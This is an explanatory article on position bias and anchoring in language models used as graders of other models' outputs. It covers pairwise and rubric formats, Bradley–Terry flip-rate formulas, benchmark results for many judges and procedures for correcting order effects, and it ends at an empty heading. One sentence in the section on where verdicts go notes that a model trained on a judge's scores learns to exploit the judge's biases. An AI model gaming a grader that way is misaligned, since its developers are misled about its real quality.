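# Position bias and anchoring in language models used as graders of AI outputs

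## How a language model grades an answer

Researchers and companies now use language models to grade text that other language models have written. This is called "LLM-as-a-judge", and the grading model is the judge. The practice arose because the alternatives have drawbacks. Human experts can assess an open-ended answer well, but they are slow and expensive. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE cost almost nothing, but they mostly count the words an output shares with a reference text. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* that such counts do badly on stories and instructional texts. A judge can read the answer itself, at a price closer to that of the metrics.

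A model grading an answer also reads the rest of the prompt, and its verdict can shift with things unrelated to quality. Position bias is a systematic effect on the verdict caused by where an answer or score option appears in the prompt. Anchoring occurs when a number or label the model has already seen, such as an earlier grader's score, pulls a later judgement toward it. The harm from either depends on the form of the verdict and how it is used.

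### Three prompts for one question

Suppose a user asks why ice floats on water and two models reply, one with a vague answer and one with a good one. An evaluator who wants a pairwise comparison puts both into a single prompt:

> Which of the two answers to this question is better? Reply "A", "B" or "tie". Question: Why does ice float on water? Answer A: Because ice is lighter than water. Answer B: Water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the liquid and floats.

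For a rating, the judge sees one answer and a scale:

> Rate the following answer for accuracy and helpfulness from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Reply with the number only. The question is: Why does ice float on water? The answer is: Because ice is lighter than water.

The evaluator can also add a rubric, meaning written criteria with a description of each score:

> Score the following answer from 1 to 5. Give 1 if the explanation is wrong, 2 if it is too vague to be right or wrong, 3 if it points loosely to the right cause, 4 if it names density, and 5 if it also explains why ice is less dense. The question is "Why does ice float on water?" The answer is "Because ice is lighter than water."

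The bare scale leaves the judge to decide whether "lighter" deserves a 2 or a 4. The rubric narrows the choice to a 2 or a 3, though two careful human graders could still disagree.

All of these formats have variants. Gu and colleagues list comparisons with no tie option, with one tie option, and with two (both good, both bad). Some rubrics are checklists. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 short science answers and ten claims to look for in each. The model answered yes or no for each claim, and the score was the number of yeses.

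Scores for the same quality, such as fluency, are different measurements when they are collected in different formats. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example from SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries with human ratings. The human raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 with five summaries in front of them at once. Later papers that checked judges against SummEval variously used a scale of 1 to 3 with a description of each score, a scale of 1 to 100, a scale of 1 to 10, and a choice between two summaries.

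### What comes out

The grader's visible output is a letter or a number, but the model also assigns a probability to every token (word or piece of a word) it could have produced at that point. Evaluators can use these probabilities if the model's provider exposes them. For a yes/no verdict, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that amount to "yes", then dividing by the total for "yes" and "no" together. Keeping only the word loses most of this information, since a 51% yes and a 99% yes look the same.

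The same goes for ratings. Say a judge puts 50% on a score of 3, 40% on 4 and 10% on 5 for one answer, and 30% on 2, 55% on 3 and 15% on 4 for another. The most likely score is 3 both times, so the answers tie, but the probability-weighted means are 3.6 and 2.85. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two methods across four judges and several prompt formats, and the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. Much of the gain came from ties. On a 9-point scale, taking the most likely score produced ties on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. On those same pairs, the mean was about 70% accurate, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

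Wang and colleagues also found that asking for an explanation before the score tends to concentrate the probability on one score. Dropping the explanation raised the small Llama model's accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3% when they used the mean of the score distribution. These were 2024 models, and it's unclear how far the result applies to judges that reason at length by default.

### Where the verdicts go

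Leaderboards are the most visible use of model judges. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench rank chat models by a judge's verdicts over many prompts. Developers also use judges in training, where the verdict becomes a reward or feedback. The trained model learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly, even when the high score comes from the judge's biases. In a revision loop, a judge reads a draft and returns something like "modification needed", and the writing model revises until the judge returns no objection. At a release gate, the score determines whether an output passes.

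A grading error matters more in some of these uses than in others. A leaderboard averages over hundreds of answers, so one wrong verdict hardly changes the result. Even so, models can score so closely that grading noise affects their ranking. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, had GPT-4o mini repeat its gradings ten times and found an uncertainty about as large as the gap between neighbouring models in the ranking. A gate may depend on a single verdict about a single answer, so one error can decide the outcome. Choosing the cut score, the lowest score that passes, is a separate problem from scoring accurately.

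### Quality as something nobody observes

Calling a verdict biased requires some idea of what it should have been. Researchers usually assume that each answer's underlying quality is a position on a scale that can't be observed directly, and that verdicts are noisy evidence of that position.

The idea dates back to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, considered an observer who compares the same two handwriting samples on different occasions and doesn't always choose the same one. In Thurstone's model, each sample has a typical perceived value, the perception on any given occasion scatters around it in a bell curve, and the observer picks whichever sample looks better at that moment. The weaker sample wins often if the two are close together and almost never if they are far apart, so the share of "better" verdicts gives the distance between them.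 In the simplest case, where every sample has the same scatter, a sample that wins 84% of the time stands about 1.4 standard deviations of that scatter above its rival.

Developers of language models often meet a close relative of this, the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered independently in 1952. It replaces the bell curve with a logistic curve, and in practice the two usually give very similar results. With qA and qB for the qualities of answers A and B:

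P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(qA − qB)))

If the "lighter than water" answer, A, has a quality of 0.4 and the density answer, B, has a quality of 1.2, the quality gap qA − qB is −0.8. Since exp(0.8) is about 2.23, A wins with probability 1/3.23, or 31%, and B wins the other 69%. A good judge would pick B nearly every time, so the real gap is presumably larger. Evaluators use the formula in reverse to estimate the gap from results. If B wins 69 comparisons out of 100, the estimated gap is log(69/31), or about 0.8 in B's favor.

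Odds therefore multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even if no judge compared A and C directly. This lets a few comparisons per answer place hundreds of answers on one scale.

The formula uses only the difference between the two qualities. Adding 10 to both leaves every probability unchanged, so comparisons alone can't show whether either answer is good enough. The formula also has no term for which answer the judge read first. The fitted q is the quality implied by this particular judge's verdicts, so if the judge favors long answers, they get a higher q.

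Ratings can be used for the same kind of estimate, but more factors have to be separated. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) had 17 open-weight models rate 1,600 SummEval summaries from 1 to 5, then fitted a model in which each score depends on the quality of the summary, the severity of the judge, the criterion, and the thresholds between adjacent scores. In this model, a 4 from a lenient judge and a 3 from a strict one can indicate the same quality.

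A judge's severity doesn't affect a comparison, because a judge that marks everything down by a point still picks the same winner. This is one of the main arguments for comparative judgement, the psychometric method of building a scale from many pairwise comparisons. The tutorial *Comparative Judgement for advancing research in applied linguistics* gives as a founding assumption that people compare two things more easily and reliably than they rate one. The evidence for this assumption is decent but not overwhelming. In one study described in the tutorial, people graded essays both ways. The rubric scores were marginally stronger, but comparisons took 51 seconds less per text.

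### Repeatable and right

Verdicts can be wrong because of random variation, which pushes them in different directions from run to run, or systematic bias, which pushes them the same way every time. Chehbouni and colleagues connect these to an old distinction in measurement theory, treating random error as a matter of reliability (whether the judge gives the same verdict again) and systematic error as a matter of validity (whether the verdict is right).

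Random variation between runs can be large. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part chat questions from 2023, *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran each judge three times, and the steadiest one, Qwen 3, gave the same judgement on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Averaging several runs reduces this variation. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 20 solutions to a spacecraft trajectory problem five times each. On a reliability scale where 1 means no noise, a single run scored 0.748 and the five-run average scored 0.937.

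Averaging repeated judgments does not reduce bias. A judge that always picks the first answer would never contradict itself over a thousand runs on the same prompts, so its reliability would be perfect. But if the better answer comes first in half the pairs, the judge is right half the time, which is no better than chance. Swapping the answers exposes the bias, because the judge then prefers the other one in every pair. A test that only repeats the same prompt would not detect it.

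Real judges can come close to this. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found that two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had repeat reliability above 0.95 and strongly favoured one position.

A judge can also have biases unrelated to position. In Zhu's checklist test, the judge accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. A gate based on those scores lets through more answers than it should, and Zhu could detect this only because the correct verdicts were known in advance. A standard reliability coefficient was nearly the same on the judge's verdicts (0.5223) as on error-free ones (0.5231), so it did not reveal the bias. That coefficient depends heavily on how much the answers differ. In Zhu's simulations, changing the set of answers while holding the judge's error rate fixed moved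 it from 0.01 to 0.68.

A judge can also be consistent but wrong because it misses changes that matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making small edits to scientific claims. Some edits changed only the wording and should not have affected the verdict. Others changed how much the claim asserted, for instance from one river basin to all basins, and should have changed the verdict. With the judges set to comparable stability, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. Testing only for stability would not have revealed the second result. The claims all concerned whether research findings overreach their evidence, so that figure may differ for other tasks.

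### The 2023 paper that made it common

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench and did more than any other paper to make this kind of grading normal. In it, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while humans agreed with each other on 81%. Both figures exclude ties, and with ties included they fall to 66% and 63%. Norman and colleagues add that a judge with 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench has a chance-corrected agreement of only about 0.48, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. If there were only two verdicts, equally common, the corrected figure would be 0.70, so part of the drop probably comes from including ties again.

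Zheng and colleagues also reported position bias in the same paper. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to get pairs of very similar answers, then showed each pair to a judge in both orders, with a prompt that said to avoid position bias. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of cases and the second in none. Part of its inconsistency came from the label "Assistant A", because renaming the assistants raised its consistency to 56.2%.

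In one example, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan, once in each order. Both times it called the first answer more detailed and gave specific reasons that would look convincing on their own, citing the advice on dress and language in one order and the advice on titles and eye contact in the other.

These figures come from judges that are long obsolete, and most newer judges show much less position bias. The test was also hard, since even people sometimes couldn't tell the paired answers apart. A judge that falls back on order only when it can't otherwise choose between two answers does less damage than one that lets order override a real difference. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5%, but Zheng and colleagues left them out of their main experiments, partly because the examples made each call four times as expensive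 and partly because a more consistent judge might not be more accurate.

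## How answer order changes a comparison

A slight preference for one position can decide a close comparison and hardly affect an easy one. Adding one term to the Bradley–Terry formula shows why. Let d be the quality advantage of the answer shown first, and let b be the judge's preference for the first position:

P(first-shown answer wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + b)))

When b is zero, this is the ordinary formula. A positive b favours the first answer and a negative b favours the second. Because b has the same units as quality, a judge with b = 0.6 treats the first answer as if its quality were 0.6 higher than it is.

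### The same preference on a close pair and an easy pair

When answer A is better than answer B by 0.2, that judge usually picks whichever comes first. If A comes first, d is 0.2 and A wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or 69%. If B comes first, d is −0.2 and B wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.4)), or 60%.

The verdict flips if the first-shown answer wins in both orders or the second-shown answer does. If the two verdicts are independent, the probability of a flip is 0.69 × 0.60 + 0.31 × 0.40, or about 54%. If A is better by 3 instead, A wins 97% of the time when it comes first and 92% when it comes second, and the probability of a flip drops to about 11%.

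Writing g for the quality gap between A and B, the sum simplifies to:

P(flip) = cosh(b) / (cosh(b) + cosh(g))

Here cosh(x) means (exp(x) + exp(−x))/2, which equals 1 at zero and grows in both directions. The judge flips more often as the order preference gets stronger, whichever position it favours, and less often as the gap widens. It flips exactly half the time when b and g are the same size.

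Some of these flips would happen without position bias. With b = 0, the formula still gives flip rates of 49.5% for the close pair and 9% for the easy one, because a judge that is nearly guessing will often contradict itself. The first-shown pick rate, the share of decisive verdicts that go to the answer displayed first, better isolates the preference for position. It is 50% for both pairs when b = 0, but with b = 0.6 it rises to 64% for the close pair and 53% for the easy one. The same judge would therefore look badly biased on a benchmark full of close pairs and almost neutral on one full of easy pairs.

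Independence is a rough assumption. Evaluators often run judges at temperature 0, where the model always produces its most likely token, so the judges mostly repeat themselves. A perfectly repeatable judge would choose the first answer whenever d + b is above zero. With b = 0.6, it would flip on every pair with a gap under 0.6 and no others. Real judges fall between this and the independent case.

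Estimating b requires judging the pair in both orders. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a version of the model that also allows ties. In log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), A's advantage over B is g + b when A comes first and g − b when it comes second. The average of the two is g, and half their difference is b. In the close pair above, A wins 69% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, which gives log-odds of 0.8 and −0.4. Their average is 0.2 and half their difference is 0.6, matching g and b.

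Testing only the first order would show that g + b is 0.8, but a judge with no order preference would give the same verdicts if the real gap were 0.8. Randomizing the order over many pairs would reveal the judge's average order preference, but not which verdicts it had changed.

### Counting flips, leans and ties

Researchers measure order effects with several statistics, and these can give quite different impressions of the same judge. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders and may declare a tie:

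| Verdicts in the two orders | Pairs |
| --- | --- |
| The same answer wins both times | 36 |
| The first-shown answer wins both times | 12 |
| The second-shown answer wins both times | 12 |
| Tie both times | 32 |
| One tie and one win | 8 |

The judge names a winner both times in 60 of the 100 pairs, so the share of decisive pairs is 60%. In 24 of those 60, it prefers a different answer after the swap, so the flip rate is 40%. Some researchers instead count any change of verdict, including a change from a win to a tie, and divide by all 100 pairs, which gives 32%. Position consistency, the share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders, is 68%, because pairs that tie in both orders count as consistent.

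If the eight mixed pairs split evenly between favoring the first and second answer shown, the first-shown pick rate is 50%. That rate indicates no position bias because the 12 flips toward the first answer cancel the 12 toward the second, even though the judge contradicts itself on 40% of the pairs where it takes a side.

Preference fairness has the same limitation. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a score from −1, where every pair leans toward the first answer, to 1, where every pair leans toward the second. The formula multiplies counts by rates and rescales the result, but it simplifies to the share of pairs that lean second minus the share that lean first. Without ties, the first-shown pick rate is (1 − preference fairness)/2, so the two measures carry the same information.

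In tests by Norman and colleagues on MT-Bench, GPT-5.4 mini's flips largely cancelled out. Its position bias, meaning how far its rate of picking the first answer shown was from 0.5, was only 0.013. Yet its verdict changed on 13.7% of the pairs when the answers were swapped.

Much of that 13.7% may be noise. About 5.7% of the model's single runs departed from its own majority verdict. If those departures are random, two runs in the same order will disagree about 11% of the time. For Qwen 3 8B, the same calculation gives 1%, but its verdict changed on 18.9% of pairs, so nearly all of those changes must come from the order. A flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often runs in the same order disagree.

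Missing verdicts can also make a judge look consistent. On one of Shi and colleagues' two benchmarks, Gemini 1.5 Flash had a position consistency of 92%, the highest of any judge, and perfect preference fairness. But it failed to return a usable verdict 96% of the time, so they discarded the result. Frequent ties can also make a judge look consistent, and this is harder to notice.

Removing the tie option isn't a full solution, because a forced choice hides how often the judge sees no difference. Zhang and colleagues show that this frequency can't be estimated from the verdicts. Suppose one judge prefers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Another prefers A 30% of the time, prefers B 20% of the time, and finds them equal in the remaining half. If the second judge splits its ties 60/40 in favor of A when forced to choose, both judges produce the same results.

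### Results on ordinary benchmarks

Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, most of them from 2023 and 2024. On MT-Bench, they paired answers from 30 models with answers from Vicuna 13B. On DevBench, a set of software development tasks, they paired solutions from 10 models with human solutions. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, for 7,040 verdicts in all.

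Researchers first checked that the verdicts were repeatable by running a sample of prompts three times at temperature 1, which lets the model's output vary. The stronger judges gave their most common verdict more than 95% of the time. Swapping the order of the answers changed verdicts much more often. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gave consistent verdicts across both orders on 82% of pairs, and Claude 3 Haiku did so on 57%.

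A judge's results on one benchmark did not reliably predict its results on the other. Claude 3 Haiku's consistency fell to 23% on DevBench, and almost every inconsistent pair favored the second answer. In an additional set of open models, Llama 4 Scout's consistency fell from 79% on the other benchmark to 12% on DevBench. Its preference fairness on DevBench was 0.88, the highest possible at that level of consistency, so it was effectively choosing whichever solution came second.

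The direction of a model's position bias could also differ between benchmarks. Gemini 1.0 Pro leaned toward the second answer on MT-Bench (0.30) and slightly toward the first on DevBench (−0.05). GPT-4 was almost neutral on MT-Bench (0.02) but leaned toward the first answer on DevBench (−0.13). Shi and colleagues found only a very weak relationship between position bias and the length of the question, the answers or the whole prompt.

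The judges were less consistent when they had to pick the best of three answers instead of the better of two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's consistency on MT-Bench fell from 82% to 67%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 70% to 34%. Some drop is natural, since three orderings now have to agree. The middle position may also have an effect. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) reports a "centrality bias" in models making choices like those in hiring and university admissions.

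Answer order affects newer judges less on average. Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges in March and April 2026, at temperature 0 and with the answers in both orders. Position bias on MT-Bench ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. For 17 of the judges, they also measured repeat reliability and how often swapping the answers changed the verdict, on MT-Bench and JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs labeled for objective correctness. On average, swapping changed 9.9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench. The table shows results for nine of the judges.

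| Judge | Position bias, MT-Bench | Repeat reliability, MT-Bench | Changed after swap, MT-Bench | Changed after swap, JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.954 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
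| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 0.935 | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.047 | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.013 | 0.889 | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

The position bias column calls for some caution. If every verdict names a winner, a consistent pair contributes one pick for each position, so only flips can move the pick rate away from 50%, and position bias can't be more than half the flip rate. Qwen 3 8B, with a position bias of 0.192 and a flip rate of 18.9%, is far over that limit, and so are several other models.

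Ties, which MT-Bench allows, are a likely explanation. If a judge with no order preference calls 10% of comparisons ties, and those ties stay in the denominator, it will pick the first answer in 45% of verdicts and score 0.05. The column also gives only the size of the bias, not which position the judge favours. The swap results are easier to interpret.

### Near-identical stories

Much larger effects appear when the two texts are almost the same. Lech Mazur, who maintains several public benchmarks of language models, announced one for position bias in a thread in April 2026 (@LechMazur, 2026). Each judge compares two lightly edited versions of one short story, then compares them again in the opposite order. It rates both stories from 1 to 7 and either picks a winner or declines to pick one. The benchmark's first version had 193 story pairs and 27 judges, according to *Ingest*, a third-party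 note about it.

The median judge flipped on 45% of its decisive pairs, and the average first-shown pick rate was 63%. Together, these April figures imply that about four in five flips favoured the story shown first, though the estimate is rough because one figure is a median and the other an average. Mazur later extended the benchmark to 36 judges in its GitHub repository, and the results were similar, with a median flip rate of 41.3% and a first-shown pick rate of 64.3%.

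GPT-5.4, with its reasoning effort set to high, had the highest flip rate in April, at 66%. When it compared two stories about a midnight bakery in both orders, it chose whichever was shown as story 1. Mazur built the benchmark after seeing the model do this in everyday use, so the behaviour also occurs outside the test.

The order also affected the ratings. The first-shown story received an average of 0.26 extra points on the 7-point scale, although the effect was reversed for Mistral Large 3. A judge that used order only to break ties could have rated the two stories equally, but many of these judges rated the first one higher. They may perceive it as better, or they may be giving ratings that fit a choice they had already made, and these results can't distinguish the two. Either way, order can bias ratings collected during a comparison.

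Ties matter here too. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, 20%, but it picked a winner in both orders on only 55% of pairs, which leaves 44 stable winners per 100 pairs. A judge that always picked a winner and flipped 45% of the time would produce 55. Which judge is better depends on what the evaluator wants, and with stories this similar, declining to choose may often be right.

For the same reason, a 45% flip rate is less serious here than it would be on pairs with a clear winner. But the judges could have avoided choosing and chose anyway, so their decisive verdicts contained much less information than they appeared to. Mazur hadn't tested longer stories as of April.

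### A strong preference for the second summary

Zhang and colleagues found an equally large effect in the opposite direction. They took 1,000 pairs of summaries from SummEval, each pair covering the same news article, and gave every pair to three judges in both orders. The judges ran at temperature 0 and could output only A, B or, for a tie, C.

| Judge | First-shown won both times | Second-shown won both times | Other change of verdict | Total changed, of 1,000 |
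| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 | 142 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27 | 273 | 29 | 329 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 | 908 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict in both orders on just 92 pairs. Even if none of those were ties in both orders, it picked the first summary in only about 5% of verdicts on decisive pairs. It was nearly useless as a judge of these summaries under this prompt when they were shown in only one order.

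Zhang and colleagues also fitted their model to the verdicts. In the units of the formula at the start of this section, b was about −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −1.1 for GPT-4o mini and −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The DeepSeek estimate is compatible with zero. A b of −4.7 multiplies the odds in favour of the second summary by about 110.

The true figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 may be even larger, because Zhang and colleagues' method underestimated b when they tested it on simulated verdicts, returning about 2.8 for a judge they had built with b = 4. The raw counts, which don't depend on the fitted model, leave little doubt about the direction of the bias.

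### Why the same judge can look mild or severe

GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both look respectable in Norman and colleagues' tests and terrible elsewhere:

| Judge | Material | How the judge answered | Verdict changed after swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | MT-Bench | Reasoning off | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | JudgeBench | Reasoning off | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Near-identical stories | High reasoning effort | 66% of decisive pairs |
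| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MT-Bench | Extended reasoning off | 12.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | JudgeBench | Extended reasoning off | 16.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | News summaries | A single letter | 90.8% |

Mazur's figure leaves out pairs without two decisive verdicts and the others include them, but this difference in counting explains little of the gap between 11% and 66%.

For GPT-5.4, the difference in quality gaps could by itself explain the difference in flip rates. If the paired stories are equally good, a 66% flip rate gives a b of about 1.3 under the flip formula. A judge with that b would flip on 11.4% of MT-Bench pairs if the typical gap there were about 3.4. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, since both benchmarks contain a range of gaps and the verdicts aren't really independent. But they show that GPT-5.4 could have one fixed preference for the first answer that is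 mostly hidden on ordinary benchmarks.

It is fairly well established that ordinary benchmarks contain many easy pairs. On more than half of the MT-Bench pairs that Shi and colleagues used, at least 12 of the 15 judges reached the same verdict.

The same explanation is less plausible for Claude Haiku 4.5. With b at −4.7, a flip rate of 12.3% on MT-Bench would require a typical gap of about 6.7. Without any order effect, the judge would favour the better answer by odds of almost 800 to 1 on a typical pair. That's conceivable for a very decisive judge, but it seems more likely that b itself was different, because of the summaries, the prompt or both.

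GPT-4o mini was in both studies, and its verdict changed on 32.9% of the summary pairs, compared with 12.7% on MT-Bench and 38.0% on JudgeBench. It was therefore more consistent under the conditions where Claude Haiku 4.5 did very badly than it was on JudgeBench. Rankings of judges don't carry over well between studies either. DeepSeek V3.2 was among the least position-biased judges on Mazur's stories but had the third-highest position bias of the 21 judges in Norman and colleagues' tests.

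### Doubt about which answer is better

A small quality gap is the proposed cause with the most evidence, though some of that evidence is weaker than it looks. Shi and colleagues found that every judge's consistency rose steeply with the gap. They measured the gap by how far a model's win rate against the fixed opponent was from 50%, using the same judge's verdicts and counting each inconsistent pair as half a win.

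The relationship between a model's win rate and the judge's consistency is partly automatic, because inconsistent pairs pull the win rate toward 50%. A model can't reach a 90% win rate unless the judge is consistent on at least 80% of that model's pairs. There is probably still a real relationship, but the curve exaggerates it.

Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino ran a cleaner test in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*. They gave five models 7,609 questions in Italian, each with one correct answer and one plausible wrong answer, and showed the answers in both orders. In the easiest version, the models also saw a passage containing the correct answer. The next version omitted the passage. In the hardest version, both answers were irrelevant to the question, so the models had no sensible basis for a choice.

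Position bias was almost absent when the models had the passage, and it increased as they had less information to judge from. Labruna and colleagues call the increase exponential. The direction is clear, but three levels of difficulty with no numerical scale can't really establish the rate. The models also had trouble with two sets of more subjective comparisons, one of answers that people had rated and one of arguments from an online debate forum.

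Removing the passage is the most informative step. It didn't change which answer was correct, so the real quality gap stayed the same, but the models became worse at detecting it. The d in the formula should therefore be the advantage the judge detects, which can be near zero even when one answer is much better.

Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini often fail to identify the correct answer on JudgeBench, and swapping the order of the answers changed their verdicts about three times as often there as on MT-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agree with JudgeBench's correct label more than 95% of the time, changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. All four models judged the same pairs, and the weaker two were presumably guessing on many of them.

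An evaluator can only partly avoid position bias by picking pairs that people consider far apart. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of conference papers whose review scores differed by more than one standard deviation, partly to avoid this bias. The model's judgments still matched across random orderings only 77% of the time. The model compared papers on one aspect at a time, and two papers with very different review scores can be about equal on a single aspect.

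### Task and prompt

Doubt can explain why a fixed preference shows up more on some pairs than on others, but not why a judge would lean toward the first answer on one benchmark and the second on another, as Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-4 did in Shi and colleagues' tests. In the formula, changing g changes the size of the lean but not its direction, so b must depend on the task, the prompt or the answers.

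The direction of the bias may depend partly on the overall quality of the options. Yin and colleagues found that models favour the first option when all the options are good and later ones when quality is lower. A Bradley–Terry model compares two answers only by their difference in quality, so any effect of their overall quality has to be included in the position term b.

This might help explain why judges preferred the story shown first in Mazur's comparisons but the summary shown second in Zhang and colleagues'. The explanation is a guess and depends on the judges having found the summaries poor, perhaps because they came from older systems. The judges, prompts and kind of text also differed.

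Prompt wording may also matter, as it did when Claude-v1 had trouble with the label "Assistant A". Zhang and colleagues used the labels "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" and allowed only a one-letter reply, while Norman and colleagues' records include a written explanation with each verdict. The labels or the reply format could have contributed to Claude Haiku 4.5's collapse on the summaries, but the two studies don't isolate their effects.

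Evaluators can test for position bias directly. *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, a guide to the R package pairwiseLLM, has users run the same pairs of writing samples in both orders under several prompt templates, then compare how consistent the judgments are and how much they favor the first sample. It tests each combination of template, provider, model and thinking setting separately. A template that works well with one model may not work well with another, and the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini suggest that these differences can be large.

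### Reasoning and model design

Reasoning before answering might make a judge less sensitive to order, but the results from Norman and colleagues are little evidence either way. They predicted that three models built for reasoning, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, would each have a position bias below 0.05, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. However, they had switched reasoning off for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 and limited Gemini 3.1 Pro to 128 tokens of it, to keep the judges comparable and to stop long reasoning from cutting off the verdict.

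The other evidence is also indirect. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the steadiest judges even though it ran without extended reasoning, so a judge doesn't need it to be consistent. GPT-5.4 ran with high reasoning effort on Mazur's stories and was the least consistent judge there, so reasoning doesn't guarantee consistency. The material changed along with the reasoning setting, so this result doesn't show that reasoning made GPT-5.4 worse. Running a judge on the same pairs with only the reasoning setting changed would show how reasoning affects that judge's consistency.

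Model architecture allows answer order to affect a comparison. In most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the model can use the first answer when processing the second, but not the reverse. Most models also encode how far apart two tokens are, which can give nearby text more influence than distant text.

These two features can have opposite effects, so the design alone doesn't imply a preference for the first or second answer. Shi and colleagues point to methods that reduce the bias by changing these internals, but providers of closed models don't give the access this requires.

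Nearly all of these judges share the same basic design, so design can't explain much of the variation between them. Training probably explains more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash come from the same company and generation, but their position biases on MT-Bench were 0.002 and 0.125. Reasoning may have contributed to this difference, since Pro had a small reasoning budget and Flash had none.

Newer models are not always less sensitive to answer order. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from February 2026, changed their verdicts on fewer than 4% of pairs in both MT-Bench and JudgeBench. GPT-5.4, released a few weeks later, changed its verdict about three times as often on MT-Bench and five times as often on JudgeBench.

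## Correcting comparisons for answer order

Evaluators have several ways to deal with a judge whose verdict depends on answer order. One pair is enough to show how they differ. Suppose that over many runs a judge picks answer A 80% of the time when A comes first and 40% of the time when A comes second. If the runs are independent, the common procedures give these results:

| Procedure | Calls per pair | Result for answer A |
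| --- | --- | --- |
| A always first | 1 | Wins 80% |
| Random order | 1 | Wins 60% |
| Both orders, averaged | 2 | Averages 60% |
| Both orders, disagreement counts as a tie | 2 | Wins 32%, ties 56%, loses 12% |
| Both orders, coin flip after a disagreement | 2 | Wins 60% |
| Estimated order effect removed | Many | Wins 62% |

### Random order

The cheapest procedure requires no extra model calls and only a few lines of code, which *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) prints in full. The program randomly picks which answer goes first, asks the grader for a verdict, and matches "first" or "second" to the corresponding answer.

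Randomizing the answer order removes the average advantage of going first over many pairs. If two models are equally good and the judge's order term b is 0.9, a model that always goes first wins 71% of the comparisons. With random order, each wins about half.

Randomizing the answer order leaves a single verdict as exposed to position bias as before. In the example pair, A has an 80% chance of winning in one order and a 40% chance in the other, and a coin flip determines the order. Random order therefore does little for a release gate.

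Randomizing the order can also hide a real difference in quality. Claude Haiku 4.5's estimated order term on news summaries was −4.7. With a quality gap of 1, a judge without an order effect would pick the better summary 73% of the time. A judge with an order term of −4.7 would pick it 51% of the time under random order, and it would take roughly 10,000 comparisons to distinguish that rate from chance.

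### Judging both orders

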